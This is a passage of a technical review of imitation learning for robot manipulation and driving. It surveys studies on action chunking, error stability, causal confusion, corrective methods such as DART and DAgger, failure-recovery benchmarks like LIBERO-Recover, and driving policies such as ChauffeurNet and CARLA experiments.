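The last column shows a test of Lazzati and colleagues' own explanation. A network trained on chunks learns to predict the same action from the current observation, from the one before it, and so on. They compare this to an ensemble, a group of models that make different errors and so do better together than alone. A policy with one fixed delay uses only one of these predictors. A policy that picked a delay between zero and nine steps at random before each action came close to chunking or beat it in every task.

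The comparison with an ensemble isn't exact, because ensembles usually improve accuracy by averaging. Averaging the predictions from different delays reduced the prediction error on Robomimic, but the success rate on Tool Hang was 42.2%, compared with 71.8% for random delays.

Groups of five independently trained networks gave mixed results too. With chunks of ten actions, averaging their predictions raised success on Transport from 12.6% to 41.5%, while picking a network at random raised it to only 22.8%. On Tool Hang, averaging gave 74.9% and random choice 86.7%. Variety among predictions helps, but the experiments don't show why random choice beats averaging on only some tasks.

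The main pattern also appeared on a real robot arm, in three tasks with 50 demonstrations each and 50 attempts per method. Random delays did at least as well as chunking. A fixed delay beat the single-step policy but generally did worse than chunking.

All these policies acted 15 to 20 times per second. At 50 to 60 actions per second, delayed policies no longer matched chunking, but they improved greatly when the robot kept runs of five actions together. Temporal consistency therefore matters at high control rates. Lazzati and colleagues suggest this is because people adjust visually guided movements only about 2 to 10 times per second, so several recorded actions may belong to a single adjustment.

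### What happens to a small error

Zhang and colleagues' guarantee for chunking assumes that the robot's own dynamics shrink any deviation by a fixed factor ρ at each step. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, checked this in twelve simulated manipulation tasks. At each state, Goyal disturbed one action by about as much as a trained policy typically errs, replayed the remaining actions unchanged, and measured how far the result was from an undisturbed run. He then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of that distance after j steps:

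ln(distance) ≈ α + λj

The error grows if λ is positive and shrinks if it is negative. Goyal classified a state as unstable only if the fitted line implied that the error at least doubled over the period measured, and as stable only if it implied that the error at least halved. In both cases, the results of repeated disturbances also had to agree well enough to determine the sign of λ.

Over 24 steps, between 0% and 5.5% of states were stable, depending on the task and on whether the states came from demonstrations or from a policy. Between 3% and 31% were unstable, and the rest were unresolved. In the ten tasks with a trained policy, Goyal also let the policy make a new prediction after every step. This often stopped an error from growing but rarely made it shrink.

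The results depend heavily on the number of steps measured. In demonstrations of Lift, a simple Robomimic task, 69.7% of states counted as unstable over eight steps and 21.1% over 24. The distance usually rose during the first few steps and then levelled off, which Goyal attributes to limits set by the geometry of the task.

Slow controllers could produce a similar pattern. In a Robomimic demonstration that Lazzati and colleagues examined, the arm took about four steps to reach a commanded position. If a disturbance appears in four equal steps and then stays the same size, the fitted λ over eight steps is 0.17, above the threshold of 0.087, so the state counts as unstable. Over 24 steps, λ is 0.023, below the threshold of 0.029, so the state counts as unresolved. Some of the apparent instability may therefore come from the arm's delay in reaching commanded positions.

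The unresolved states don't refute the stability assumption either, because errors there could be shrinking slowly. With ρ = 0.98, an error would shrink by 38% in 24 steps, too little for the state to count as stable. But the minimum chunk length in Zhang and colleagues' theorem is proportional to 1/ln(1/ρ), so it would be about five times as long as with ρ = 0.9. If errors neither grow nor shrink, ρ is 1 and the theorem gives no guarantee. Lazzati and colleagues' bound requires only that errors don't grow, so it could still apply then, though not in the unstable states.

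Both studies include the Tool Hang task. Chunking raised success there from 28.0% to 75.2%, yet Goyal found only 1.4% of states stable over 24 steps. Strong contraction is therefore unlikely to be the main reason chunking works in that task.

Goyal's study is a single-author preprint, so it needs replication. He injected one error at a time, whereas a learned policy makes new errors at every step. He also cautions that the measurements don't determine the best chunk length.

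### Copying the wrong cue

Lazzati and colleagues report that policies with a memory of past observations usually do much worse than delayed ones, even though memory should solve the problem of pauses by letting the policy count how long the arm has been still. They think this is because a network with a longer history must learn to handle many more possible inputs from the same small set of demonstrations. Goyal cites contrary evidence from Zeng and colleagues (2026), in which the advantage of chunking shrinks as the policy's memory gets longer.

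An older explanation for the trouble with memory is causal confusion, in which a policy relies on a cue that accompanies the expert's action but doesn't cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes the problem using the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A policy whose input includes the light may learn to brake in response to it instead of to what is happening on the road.

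"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" tested whether giving an imitator more information can make it perform worse. The experiments covered several simulated tasks, including Atari games with the player's previous action drawn on the screen. Imitators trained with this extra cue predicted the expert's actions more accurately on held-out data but scored worse when they played. To fix this, the researchers trained a network to work with any subset of the possible cues, then found the best subset by asking the expert a few questions or by trying out different subsets in the game.

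Spencer and colleagues, whose braking car has the same fault, argued in 2021 that causal confusion is ordinary covariate shift made worse by feedback. They divided imitation problems into three regimes:

- In the easy regime, the learner can represent the expert's policy, so plain cloning works with enough demonstrations.
- In the middle regime, the learner can't represent the expert exactly, but the demonstrations cover the states it reaches. A simulator can reveal which of those states need more weight in training, without further help from the expert.
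- In the hard regime, the learner reaches states that the demonstrations don't cover, and it needs new labels from the expert.

Spencer and colleagues found that plain behavioural cloning did very well on standard simulated benchmarks. They concluded that these benchmarks belonged to the easy regime and called for harder ones.

Later results support them but also show that the regime depends on the test conditions. Yoon and Seo (2026), in *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, compared plain cloning with three more elaborate methods on four simulated robots. Under the original conditions, cloning scored within about a point of the best method on every robot. When they added random noise to the state, the score for Walker2d, the two-legged robot, fell from 109.3 to as low as 1.3.

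On Libero-90, more demonstrations help single-step policies catch up with action chunking, as we would expect in the easy regime. Chunking led by 39 points with 10 demonstrations per task, 31 with 25 and 20 with 50. The gap may never close completely, because a policy that sees only the current observation can't reproduce a demonstrator's pauses of fixed length.

Lazzati and colleagues give a simpler example of this limit. A demonstrator starts somewhere in a long corridor, picks a direction at random and walks to that end. A clone that sees only its position must choose a direction again at every step, in proportion to how often demonstrators walked each way from that point. If the time limit is just long enough to walk the whole corridor, the demonstrator always succeeds, but the clone succeeds only about 86% of the time, even with unlimited demonstrations.

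### Noise and expert intervention

Remedies for drift differ most in what they ask of the expert and the engineer.

| Remedy | Extra work for the expert | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Noise during demonstrations | Performing the task while something disturbs it | A level of disturbance that is safe and useful |
| Intervention | Watching the learner and taking over | A setting where an unreliable policy can run |
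| Noise added to recordings | None | A way to calculate the route back |
| Supplementary data | None | Many recordings of other behaviour |
| Reweighting | None | Some data from every state that matters |
| Stopping | Performing the task in the new environment | A safe way to stop or hand over |

DART, which Laskey and colleagues introduced in 2017, disturbs the expert's actions and records what the expert intended, much like Zhang and colleagues' method. It also fits the noise to the learner's mistakes. Let Σ̂ be the covariance matrix of the differences between the learner's and the expert's actions, which describes how large the errors are in each direction. For an episode of T steps, the noise has covariance

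Σ = α Σ̂ / (T tr Σ̂)

The trace, tr Σ̂, is the average squared error per step, and α is an estimate of the final policy's total squared error over the episode. The noise is strongest in the directions where the learner errs most, and α sets its overall size.

Laskey and colleagues reported an average improvement of 62% over plain cloning on a robot that had to grasp objects in clutter. The engineer has to choose the parameter α without knowing how good the final policy will be, and a poor choice may require collecting demonstrations again. The expert also has to work against the disturbances, which would be risky in a delicate task.

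Expert interventions provide data on the learner's own mistakes. In some versions of DAgger, control can switch between learner and expert from one step to the next, which makes the system hard for people to steer. HG-DAgger, a human-gated version from 2019, lets the expert decide when to take control and when to hand it back. This gives cleaner corrections, but the new data cover only the problems the expert notices in time.

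Wang and Kantor (2026), in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, combine interventions with noise that the expert never experiences. They find the directions in which a diffusion policy errs by comparing its predictions with recorded interventions. To find the size of the errors, they run the policy in simulation while pulling its actions towards the recording. They repeat this with progressively weaker pulls, measure how far from the recorded path the robot settles each time, and estimate how far away it would settle with no pull. The software then picks random states within that range and calculates a smooth movement from each back to the recorded path.

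The test used a simulated three-jointed arm that moved among obstacles in two dimensions, starting from 500 demonstrations. Plain cloning succeeded in 68.0% of attempts. After five rounds of interventions, HG-DAgger reached 87.3%, and adding the calibrated noise raised this to 89.3%. The best of five fixed noise levels gave 89.2%, so calibration mainly avoided the need to try all five. Large noise helped in early rounds but hurt in later ones, when the policy was making smaller mistakes.

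In a more realistic simulation, where an arm had to reach a lever in a cluttered engine room, cloning succeeded in 58.0% of attempts. HG-DAgger did no better, with 57.4% after one round and 58.1% after two. This was because most failures were collisions within the first second, when interventions could provide little data. With calibrated noise, the rates were 68.8% and 63.4%. The standard errors were four to six points, so the size of the gain from noise is uncertain.

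A planning program served as the expert in both simulations, and Wang and Kantor have yet to test the method with human interventions. The method also depends on being able to calculate the way back, as Pomerleau did for the edge of the road. The calculation is fairly simple when the actions are target joint positions, but a robot could not use it to work out how to pick up something it had dropped.

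### Extra data and different weights

Recordings of beginners, mediocre policies or even random behaviour can cover states that an expert never visits. Copying all of them equally would teach bad habits. Yoon and Seo's method, RAIL, therefore trains a second network, called a discriminator, to estimate the probability d that a state and action came from the expert. Training then multiplies the loss for that pair by

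w = d/(1 − d)

A pair that looks equally likely to come from either source gets a weight of 1, while a pair with a 10% chance of being the expert's gets about 0.11. The policy can so learn from the parts of a beginner's recording where the beginner acted as an expert might have, and largely ignore the rest.

The table compares RAIL with plain cloning and with CCIL, which learns a model of the dynamics and uses it to generate corrective examples. A score of 100 is roughly expert performance, and σ is the strength of the noise that Yoon and Seo added to the state.

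| Robot | Cloning, σ = 0 | RAIL, σ = 0 | Cloning, σ = 0.2 | CCIL, σ = 0.2 | RAIL, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 95.0 | 94.5 | 10.5 | 53.7 | 62.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 92.4 | 93.3 | 6.0 | 42.4 | 49.6 |
| Walker2d | 109.3 | 108.8 | 1.3 | 22.7 | 48.6 |
| Ant | 92.9 | 92.6 | 5.6 | 21.8 | 38.7 |

RAIL kept about 40% to 65% of its original score under the strongest noise. Yoon and Seo also found that broad supplementary data, even from random policies, helped more than near-expert data with narrower coverage. But RAIL uses both supplementary data and a new way of weighting it, so its lead over plain cloning doesn't show how much each contributes. Some of the supplementary data came from a dataset that mixes mediocre and expert runs, and an engineer with a new robot may have nothing comparable. Random noise is also a limited test because it isn't aimed at the robot's particular weaknesses.

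Weights can also correct demonstrations that cover the right states in the wrong proportions. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a recording device that samples more often in some rooms than in others. Pomerleau had a similar problem when a long straight road filled his training data with near-identical images.

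Their method, DrilDICE, looks for the distribution of states where the current policy would do worst, then trains the policy to do better there. It considers only distributions that some policy could produce under the environment's dynamics, because otherwise all the weight would go to the single worst state. It also penalises distributions that are far from the data. Seo and colleagues report that DrilDICE did better than existing offline methods across several kinds of uneven sampling, including in a small grid world with four rooms. However, the method assumes that every recorded action is the expert's, and reweighting cannot help with states that have no recordings.

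### Stopping in unfamiliar states

A policy that can't act reliably in a new environment could stop before it does harm. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) prove guarantees for this approach, which they call selective imitation. The learner has ordinary demonstrations from the training environment, and recordings of the same expert in the new environment that show the states but not the actions. For example, dashcam footage from another city shows where skilled drivers went but not how they moved the steering wheel.

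For a deterministic expert, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It finds the candidate policies that match every action in the ordinary demonstrations.
2. It chooses one of them to control the robot.
3. It uses the recordings from the new environment to select a small group of the others as validators.
4. The robot acts for as long as every validator would choose the same action, and stops at the first disagreement.

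If the expert's policy is among the candidates, a state where they all agree is safe even if it is new. Using every candidate as a validator would be most cautious, but the robot might then stop all the time, even in the training environment. A small group is enough, by symmetry. Suppose we draw nine validators and one challenger at random from the same distribution over candidates. Each of the ten is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the policy in control, so the challenger disagrees before all the validators in at most a tenth of the recordings. Goel and colleagues extend this argument to protect against any candidate, including the expert's own policy.

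With n recordings from each environment and N candidates, how often the policy stops in the training environment falls roughly in proportion to √(ln N/n). So does how much worse than the expert it does in the new environment before it stops, measured as a share of the largest possible cost. Halving both takes about four times as many recordings, and the length of the episode doesn't otherwise affect the rate if the policy uses the same parameters at every step. For stochastic experts, halving the part of the general bound that depends on the ordinary demonstrations takes 32 times as many demonstrations, and there is no known efficient way to run the algorithm.

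The guarantee doesn't limit how often the policy stops in an environment very different from the training one. A policy could stop at the first step, which would avoid harm but leave the task undone. The guarantee also requires recordings of the expert in the new environment, so it doesn't cover unforeseen changes.

Stopping can itself be dangerous, for example in a car at speed. Goel and colleagues therefore also analyse a version in which the expert takes over. They bound the loss over the whole episode, including any loss after the handover that results from the learner's earlier actions. This version assumes that the expert is ready to take control as soon as the validators disagree.

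## Tests of robot policies in unfamiliar scenes and after failures

Lazzati and colleagues mostly tested robots in the scenes where people had recorded the demonstrations. A robot at work will also encounter unfamiliar rooms and objects, and it will sometimes drop something in any room. These two problems need different tests, because a policy that pours water well in an unfamiliar kitchen may still fail after the bottle tips over. One test uses a scene or object that is new from the start, while the other uses a familiar scene in which the robot has reached a bad state midway through the task, such as having a bottle lying across its path.

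Many recent tests use vision-language-action models, which are pretrained on images and text, then trained on robot demonstrations to turn camera images and a written instruction into actions. π0-FAST outputs actions as tokens, one after another. SmolVLA and π0.5 use a second network to generate continuous actions by flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion. Training either design to copy the recorded actions is ordinary behavioural cloning.

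Pretraining can help a policy recognise a mug that no demonstrator used, but it doesn't show the robot how to pick up a mug it has knocked over. The demonstrations seldom show this either, as Landeg and Tambe point out in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026).

### Demonstrations from many places

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), by researchers at Tsinghua University and two Shanghai institutes, measured how success in new places depends on the variety of the demonstrations. The researchers recorded over 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran more than 15,000 attempts on real robots. They trained a separate diffusion policy for each task.

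Most of the measurements come from two tasks. In one, the robot picks up a bottle, pours water into a mug and puts the bottle on a coaster. In the other, it places a computer mouse on a mouse pad, facing forward. The researchers varied the training data in three ways:

- 32 objects in one environment
- one object in 32 environments
- 32 environments, each with its own object

The researchers recorded about 120 demonstrations for each object, environment or object-environment pair. They trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 objects, environments or pairs, using all or a fraction of the demonstrations. Every test used objects or environments missing from the training data. A tester awarded up to three points for each stage of the task, and the score S is the share of available points that the policy earned.

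With all the demonstrations, the shortfall from a perfect score roughly followed a power law:

1 − S ≈ βX^(−α)

X is the number of training objects, environments or pairs, and β and α are positive constants that the researchers fitted to the results. With 32 pairs, the mouse policy scored about 0.93. The researchers calculated that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs, which implies that halving the shortfall takes nearly four times as many pairs. Each fit has only six data points, and the researchers did not test the prediction.

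New objects were easier to handle than new environments. Training on eight objects was enough for a score above 0.8 on unseen ones.

Adding demonstrations in the same places stopped helping at about 50 per pair. Scores levelled off at about 400 demonstrations with 8 pairs, 800 with 16 and 1,600 with 32. Spreading a fixed number of demonstrations over more environments still improved the score. A likely reason is that another demonstration at the same desk adds hand positions close to those already in the data, while the background and lighting stay the same. A demonstration in a new room changes the background and lighting too, so the network learns not to depend on them. The small deviations around the expert's path in Simchowitz and colleagues' theorem wouldn't provide this variety.

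The researchers therefore recommended collecting 50 demonstrations in each of 32 environments, with a different object each time. They tested the resulting policies in eight new environments, with two new objects in each. In 40 attempts at each task, the robots succeeded 85.0% of the time at pouring water, 92.5% at placing the mouse, 87.5% at folding towels and 90.0% at unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data for the towel and charger tasks in one afternoon.

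Pretraining also helped the policies generalise. Each policy started with a pretrained image network, which then continued to learn from the demonstrations. On the pouring task, this gave a score of 0.90. Training the same network from scratch gave 0.03, and leaving the pretrained network unchanged gave 0.00. A policy's behaviour in states without demonstrations can therefore depend on data that contain no robot actions, which makes it hard to calculate an upper limit on performance from the demonstrations alone.

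### Large policies in altered scenes

Each of those policies performed one task, whereas π0.5 (Black and colleagues, 2025) is a single model for many tasks. Its developers emphasised its "open-world generalization", and *Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites it among policies that can clean unfamiliar homes. In Landeg and Tambe's tests on the standard version of LIBERO, the simulated benchmark, it succeeded in 97.0% of attempts across four groups of tasks.

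Altered versions of LIBERO are much harder. Landeg and Tambe cite one of them, LIBERO-Plus, as evidence that modest changes to the camera viewpoint, the robot's starting position or the contents of the scene can sharply reduce the success of large vision-language-action models.

Another version, LIBERO-Pro, either swaps the positions of objects or changes the instruction so that the robot has to handle a different object. The table gives the percentage success rates that *Recova* reproduces from earlier publications. MolmoAct2 is a newer vision-language-action model, and the table shows results for its LIBERO version.

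| Group of tasks | π0.5, objects swapped | π0.5, new instruction | MolmoAct2, objects swapped | MolmoAct2, new instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 17 | 1 | 52 | 24 |
| Goal | 38 | 0 | 20 | 21 |
| Spatial | 20 | 1 | 27 | 57 |

π0.5 averaged 12.8% and MolmoAct2 33.5%. The scenes in these tests are close to the training scenes, but the right movement is different. π0.5's near-zero scores with new instructions suggest that it had learned a fixed movement for each familiar task and kept repeating it. MolmoAct2 did much better with new instructions, so the problem isn't equally severe in every model of this kind.

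Scores were also low on MolmoSpaces, a benchmark with a wide variety of simulated scenes. π0.5 succeeded in 62% of attempts at closing things such as drawers, 28% at picking up objects, 18% at opening things and 10% at moving an object to a new place. These results are consistent with the roughly 90% success in the 2024 study, because each policy in that study learned a single task from demonstrations in 32 environments and was tested on that task in similar places.

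### Starting from a failure

*LIBERO-Recover* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) tests whether a policy can finish a task after something has gone wrong. The researchers ran several policies on the standard LIBERO tasks and saved the simulator's state from runs that failed. A vision-language model located the failure in each video and labelled what recovery would require, and four experienced robot operators reviewed the labels. The benchmark contains 2,178 scenarios from 130 tasks, at four levels of difficulty.

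| Level | What the robot has to do | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeat the failed action, such as a missed grasp | 33% |
| 2 | Adjust the action because the object has moved or turned | 22% |
| 3 | Restore the object before continuing, such as retrieving a displaced bowl | 14% |
| 4 | Put right something else in the scene, such as an obstacle | 3% |

These averages give equal weight to six policies and four groups of tasks. Scores don't always fall from one level to the next. For example, GR00T N1.5, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA, scored 7.4% at level 1 and 13.2% at level 2 on the LIBERO-Spatial tasks. Seven of the 16 figures for another model, OpenVLA-OFT, are identical to those for π0, which may be a copying error. Leaving OpenVLA-OFT out changes the averages by no more than about three percentage points.

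Each attempt uses the original instruction and has a limit of 520 steps. On LIBERO-Spatial, both policies did far worse from these states than from the standard starting positions.

| Policy | Standard start | After a failure | After a failure, with recovery demonstrations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6% | 15.6% | 17.8% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 92.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% |

The recovery demonstrations came from four people who took control of the simulated arm in 413 failure scenarios. They recorded 3,184 recoveries, and the benchmark excludes the scenarios they used. Liu and colleagues still used behavioural cloning, training the policies on these recordings together with the ordinary demonstrations.

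The extra data made little difference on the standard tasks. GR00T N1.5's average success rate across the four groups rose from 86.5% to 87.2%, while OpenVLA-OFT's fell from 97.1% to 96.6%. GR00T N1.5 had many more failures to correct than OpenVLA-OFT.

Videos of the failures show policies continuing as if the previous action had worked. After missing a black bowl, one robot moved its empty gripper to the plate where the bowl should have gone. In another scene, a juice container had fallen on its side, and a policy trained with the recovery data still reached for it as if it were upright.

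Better training might achieve more. The training run on the mixed data was long enough to cover only about half of it. The human operators also demonstrated an average of nearly eight recoveries per scenario, but there were fewer than four scenarios for each type of task. If variety matters for failures as it did for rooms and objects in the 2024 study, recoveries from a wider variety of failures would help more than repeated recoveries from the same ones, though Liu and colleagues did not test this.

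### What the failure scores measure

The benchmark contains states where a policy had already failed, so it leaves out many of the states from which policies recover by themselves. OpenVLA-OFT's 15.6% success rate on the benchmark is therefore not its success rate across all states outside its training data.

For example, suppose a policy makes a serious mistake in 20 out of 100 episodes, recovers in 17 of them (85%) and fails in the other three. A benchmark that collected states only from the three failures might give it a score close to zero. The better a policy is at recovering, the more of its remaining failures are unusually difficult cases.

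*LIBERO-Recover* shows signs of this selection effect. Liu and colleagues also report success rates for the part of each run before the failure. Averaged over the policies, these were 15.0% on LIBERO-Spatial and 38.3% on LIBERO-Object, which was the highest of the four groups. Yet OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T N1.5 each succeed in at least 92% of standard attempts on both groups. The runs in the benchmark were therefore probably difficult even before the recorded failure.

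Other features of the test may lower the scores. In half the attempts, the robot starts with its gripper closed, which is unusual in LIBERO, and the software moves loose objects by up to two centimetres. The policies also differ from the published models of the same names, because Liu and colleagues rebuilt and trained them in a common software framework.

One way to avoid selecting for failure is to disturb the robot on a fixed schedule, whether or not the policy would have failed. *Imagining Recovery* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this on LIBERO-Long, a group of ten long tasks. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which each policy still completed the task.

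| Disturbance | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sudden force knocks the arm off course | 18.7 | 37.0 | 15.7 |
| The gripper opens and drops the object | 65.0 | 65.0 | 46.0 |
| The target object moves by 12 cm | 13.5 | 43.8 | 16.3 |
| The target object tips over | 10.3 | 28.0 | 15.5 |
| Average | 26.9 | 43.5 | 23.4 |

These scores are also low, so the selection effect can't fully explain the policies' weak results on *LIBERO-Recover*. As in that benchmark, the policies did best when they could repeat an ordinary action, in this case picking up the dropped object. But the disturbances are artificial, and a policy's own mistakes may be easier or harder to recover from. A single figure can't describe performance outside the training data unless it accounts for how often each kind of state will arise.

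### Shorter chunks after a failure

In Lazzati and colleagues' experiments, action chunking, which executes several actions from one observation, helped on the standard LIBERO tasks. In *LIBERO-Recover*, however, success after a failure declined as the number of actions executed per observation rose from 4 to 32. The largest drops generally came with the longer chunks.

The two findings are compatible. Acting on an older observation can help while the policy's errors are small, but after a failed grasp, the robot may continue as if it were holding an object that is still on the table. A shorter chunk lets the policy respond sooner. The test didn't include single-step policies, so it doesn't show that making a new prediction at every step would be best.

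The evidence for a precise chunk length is weak. *LIBERO-Recover* describes policies that predict eight actions at a time, so it isn't clear how they executed 16 or 32 from one observation without changing the prediction length. A better design might use longer chunks while the task is going well and shorter ones after a failure, but the paper doesn't test this.

Information from before the failure could also help a policy work out what has changed. Liu and colleagues report that adding it raised OpenVLA-OFT's average score after failures from 20.8% to 26.8%, but the four scores behind the 20.8% figure average 23.0%. They also describe the extra input inconsistently, as the first image of the task in one place and the eight preceding observations in another. According to the appendix, the policies with this input followed the same training recipe as those trained on recovery demonstrations.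 OpenVLA-OFT averaged 25.4% with that recipe and no extra input, so on this comparison the input added only 1.4 points. GR00T N1.5's score fell from 21.2% to 18.9% on the same comparison.

### Learning to recover, or returning to familiar states

Recovery demonstrations can have a much larger effect when they target one robot's failures on a few tasks. *Recova* uses a form of DAgger on real two-armed robots. A vision-language model monitors each attempt and flags when the robot needs help. If the policy has stalled but the scene is intact, a person demonstrates the task. If the scene needs repair, a separate recovery policy can try to carry out an instruction such as "push the stuck ring down". A person takes over if no learned skill applies or the recovery attempt fails.

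The software trains the task policy on successful attempts and human task demonstrations. It trains the recovery policy on human recoveries and its own successful recoveries.

The robot was tested on four tasks: packing a pencil box, stacking rings, drawing a mahjong tile and discarding one. Its average success rate rose from 23.8% to 77.5% after the DAgger training, and to 87.5% when it could also use the recovery policy. While the robot was learning to draw a tile, people took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth.

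These gains show that supervised learning can teach useful recoveries. But each success rate comes from only 20 attempts per task, and no comparison policy was trained on the same amount of data from ordinary demonstrations alone. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more training data, rather than from the recovery data in particular.

The training in *Recova* is a form of DAgger, so it counts as interactive imitation rather than strict behavioural cloning. Not all of the examples come from an expert, because the training data also include the robot's own successful attempts. The complete system also uses a separate model to decide when to recover. In simulation, it uses recovery programs written by a coding agent, so its 78.8% average on LIBERO-Pro is not a result for imitation alone.

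Another approach returns the robot to a more familiar position without changing its policy. Landeg and Tambe's method, Backtrack, uses thousands of attempts labelled as successes or failures to train a small network to predict failure from the policy's internal activity. When the network predicts a failure, a controller retraces the arm's recent movements, and then the original policy runs again.

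On LIBERO-Long, Backtrack raised SmolVLA's success rate from 61.0% to 68.4%, π0-FAST's from 85.3% to 92.4% and π0.5's from 94.7% to 96.3%. The policies had the same time limit with and without Backtrack, so extra time can't explain the gains. The improvement for π0.5 is less certain, because it was only 0.7 points on the two sets of random starting conditions that Landeg and Tambe had not used to choose the controller's settings.

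Backtracking can also interrupt an attempt that would have succeeded. Let F be the share of attempts that normally fail and S the share that normally succeed. If backtracking rescues a fraction c of the failures and spoils a fraction b of the successes, the success rate changes by

cF − bS

On LIBERO-Object, π0.5 normally succeeds 124 times for every failure. A recovery method that turned 1% of those successes into failures would therefore lower the success rate, even if it rescued every attempt that would otherwise fail. This helps explain why Backtrack had little effect, or slightly reduced success, on several groups of easier tasks.

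CoRe, the method in *Imagining Recovery*, can deliberately put a displaced object back, which Backtrack does only by accident. When the policy's internal activity becomes unusual, CoRe finds an earlier moment when the task was still going well. It generates images of how the scene would look if the policy continued from there, and uses them to choose a state just before the robot would touch an object. The robot then moves its arm and any important displaced objects to match that state, and the policy resumes.

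In the tests with scheduled disturbances, CoRe raised π0.5's average success rate from 43.5% to 88.2%. These tests were simulated, and software rather than the robot arm put the objects back. After allowing for how often the arm could have grasped them, Zhang and colleagues estimate a success rate of 81.9%. They also tested CoRe on a real robot that moved the objects itself. In the two conditions with physical disturbances, CoRe raised π0.5's successes from 9 to 17 out of 20 attempts and from 4 to 19 out of 20.

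Backtrack and CoRe use failure detection and a separate controller to bring the robot or the scene closer to states that the cloned policy can already handle. They leave the policy itself unchanged, so it doesn't learn what to do in new states.

Reinforcement learning can produce new corrective actions. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCoVLA*, keep the original policy and train additional policies in simulation to correct its actions. During a recovery, the robot executes

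a = a_base + a_correction

Here a_base is the cloned policy's action and a_correction is the change the additional policy has learned to make. A vision-language model identifies the type of failure and selects the relevant rewards, such as one for grasping a dropped object. Another reward, for moving the object to its destination, applies only after the robot has grasped it.

The tests covered organising a toolbox, sorting vegetables and throwing away drink cans. In simulation, the average success rate rose from 36.7% with π0.5 alone to 66.7% with the full method. Removing the rule that activates rewards in stages lowered the rate to 48.3%. On a physical robot, the full method reached 61.7% without further training on that robot.

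ReCoVLA learns its corrections by trial and error with rewards, so it is not pure imitation. It also depends on recognising a failure that the engineers have already reproduced in simulation. If the failure is of an unknown type, the robot continues with the original policy.

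## Evidence from driving

Driving offers far more recorded data than robot manipulation. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used 447,000 hours of driving by safety drivers at Waymo, a self-driving car company, in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*. But dangerous states are rare even in a dataset of that size.

Other road users also react to the policy. A driver behind may brake, or a pedestrian may wait at the kerb. These reactions make driving harder than a task with no one else present. But other road users seldom want the policy to fail, so driving is easier than a contest with an opponent who looks for weaknesses.

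Most experiments take place in simulators. In a common method called log replay, the policy controls one car from a recording and everyone else moves exactly as they did originally. Replayed drivers can't react to the policy, for example by braking if it stops unexpectedly, so log replay can count collisions that a real driver would have avoided.

### Synthetic departures from the expert's path

In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale trained a driving policy at Waymo on recordings equal to about 60 days of continuous driving. The network receives an overhead map on which separate software has drawn the road, the traffic lights, the planned route and the other road users. It outputs the car's path for the next two seconds, which a controller converts into steering and acceleration.

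Models trained by plain cloning got stuck behind parked cars on narrow streets or hit them. Bansal and colleagues therefore altered recorded paths, much as ALVINN had shifted road images. They moved a path's midpoint by up to half a metre along each axis, turned the car there by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to the original.

Some of the altered paths hit other vehicles or ran off the road. To keep the network from copying these, Bansal and colleagues penalised predicted positions that overlapped with an obstacle or were off the road. They also switched off the imitation loss for a random half of the training examples, so the network learned from those examples only through the other losses.

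ChauffeurNet compared five versions of a driving policy in simulation, with 20 variations of each situation. All five handled stop signs, red lights and ordinary lane following. When the car started off-centre on the approach to a bend, the version trained only to copy the expert never recovered. Adding altered paths to the training data was enough for recovery at lower speeds, and the two versions that also reduced the role of imitation in training recovered every time.

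Passing a parked car was harder. The full version hit the car in 10% of attempts, and every other version hit it in about half. The altered paths taught the policy to return to its lane, but it needed the penalties and less imitation to get around an obstacle reliably. The full version was sometimes too aggressive behind a slow car, and grazed the edge of the road while trying to overtake.

### Cars that stop and don't restart

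Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. Their expert was a program with access to the exact position of every vehicle and pedestrian. The learner received only a camera image, its own speed and a route command, such as "take the next right". The demonstrations came from one town and included noise in the controls, which added some variety.

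Their NoCrash test counts an attempt as successful if the car reaches its destination in time without a significant collision. The table shows the percentage success rates for their best cloned policy trained on 10 hours of demonstrations.

| Traffic | Training town and weather | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 90 |
| Regular | 83 | 56 |
| Dense | 42 | 24 |

On empty streets, performance was about the same in the new town. It dropped much more in dense traffic, even in the training town. The two methods with extra supervision in this comparison also did badly in dense traffic, so the problem isn't unique to plain cloning. It may be partly due to the input, because a single image doesn't show how fast another car is moving.

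In many failures, the car stopped and did not start again, which Codevilla and colleagues call the inertia problem. In the recordings, a stationary car is nearly always stationary a moment later. The policy can therefore learn to associate low speed with not pressing the accelerator, a form of causal confusion. After stopping at a red light, it may fail to move when the light turns green.

To reduce failures to restart after stopping, Codevilla and colleagues also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image. This encourages the network to use visual cues, such as a clear road ahead. In the new town, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but some cars still failed to restart.

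More demonstrations made the inertia problem worse. Codevilla and colleagues compared 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of training data, and 10 hours gave the best results in most conditions. The extra hours came from the same town and added more ordinary driving than unusual events. This fits the robot experiments in which more demonstrations at the same locations eventually stopped helping.

The order of the training examples and the network's random starting weights also affected the results. Codevilla and colleagues report that success in dense traffic could vary by up to 42% between training runs, so small differences between single runs mean little.

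### Failures by difficulty

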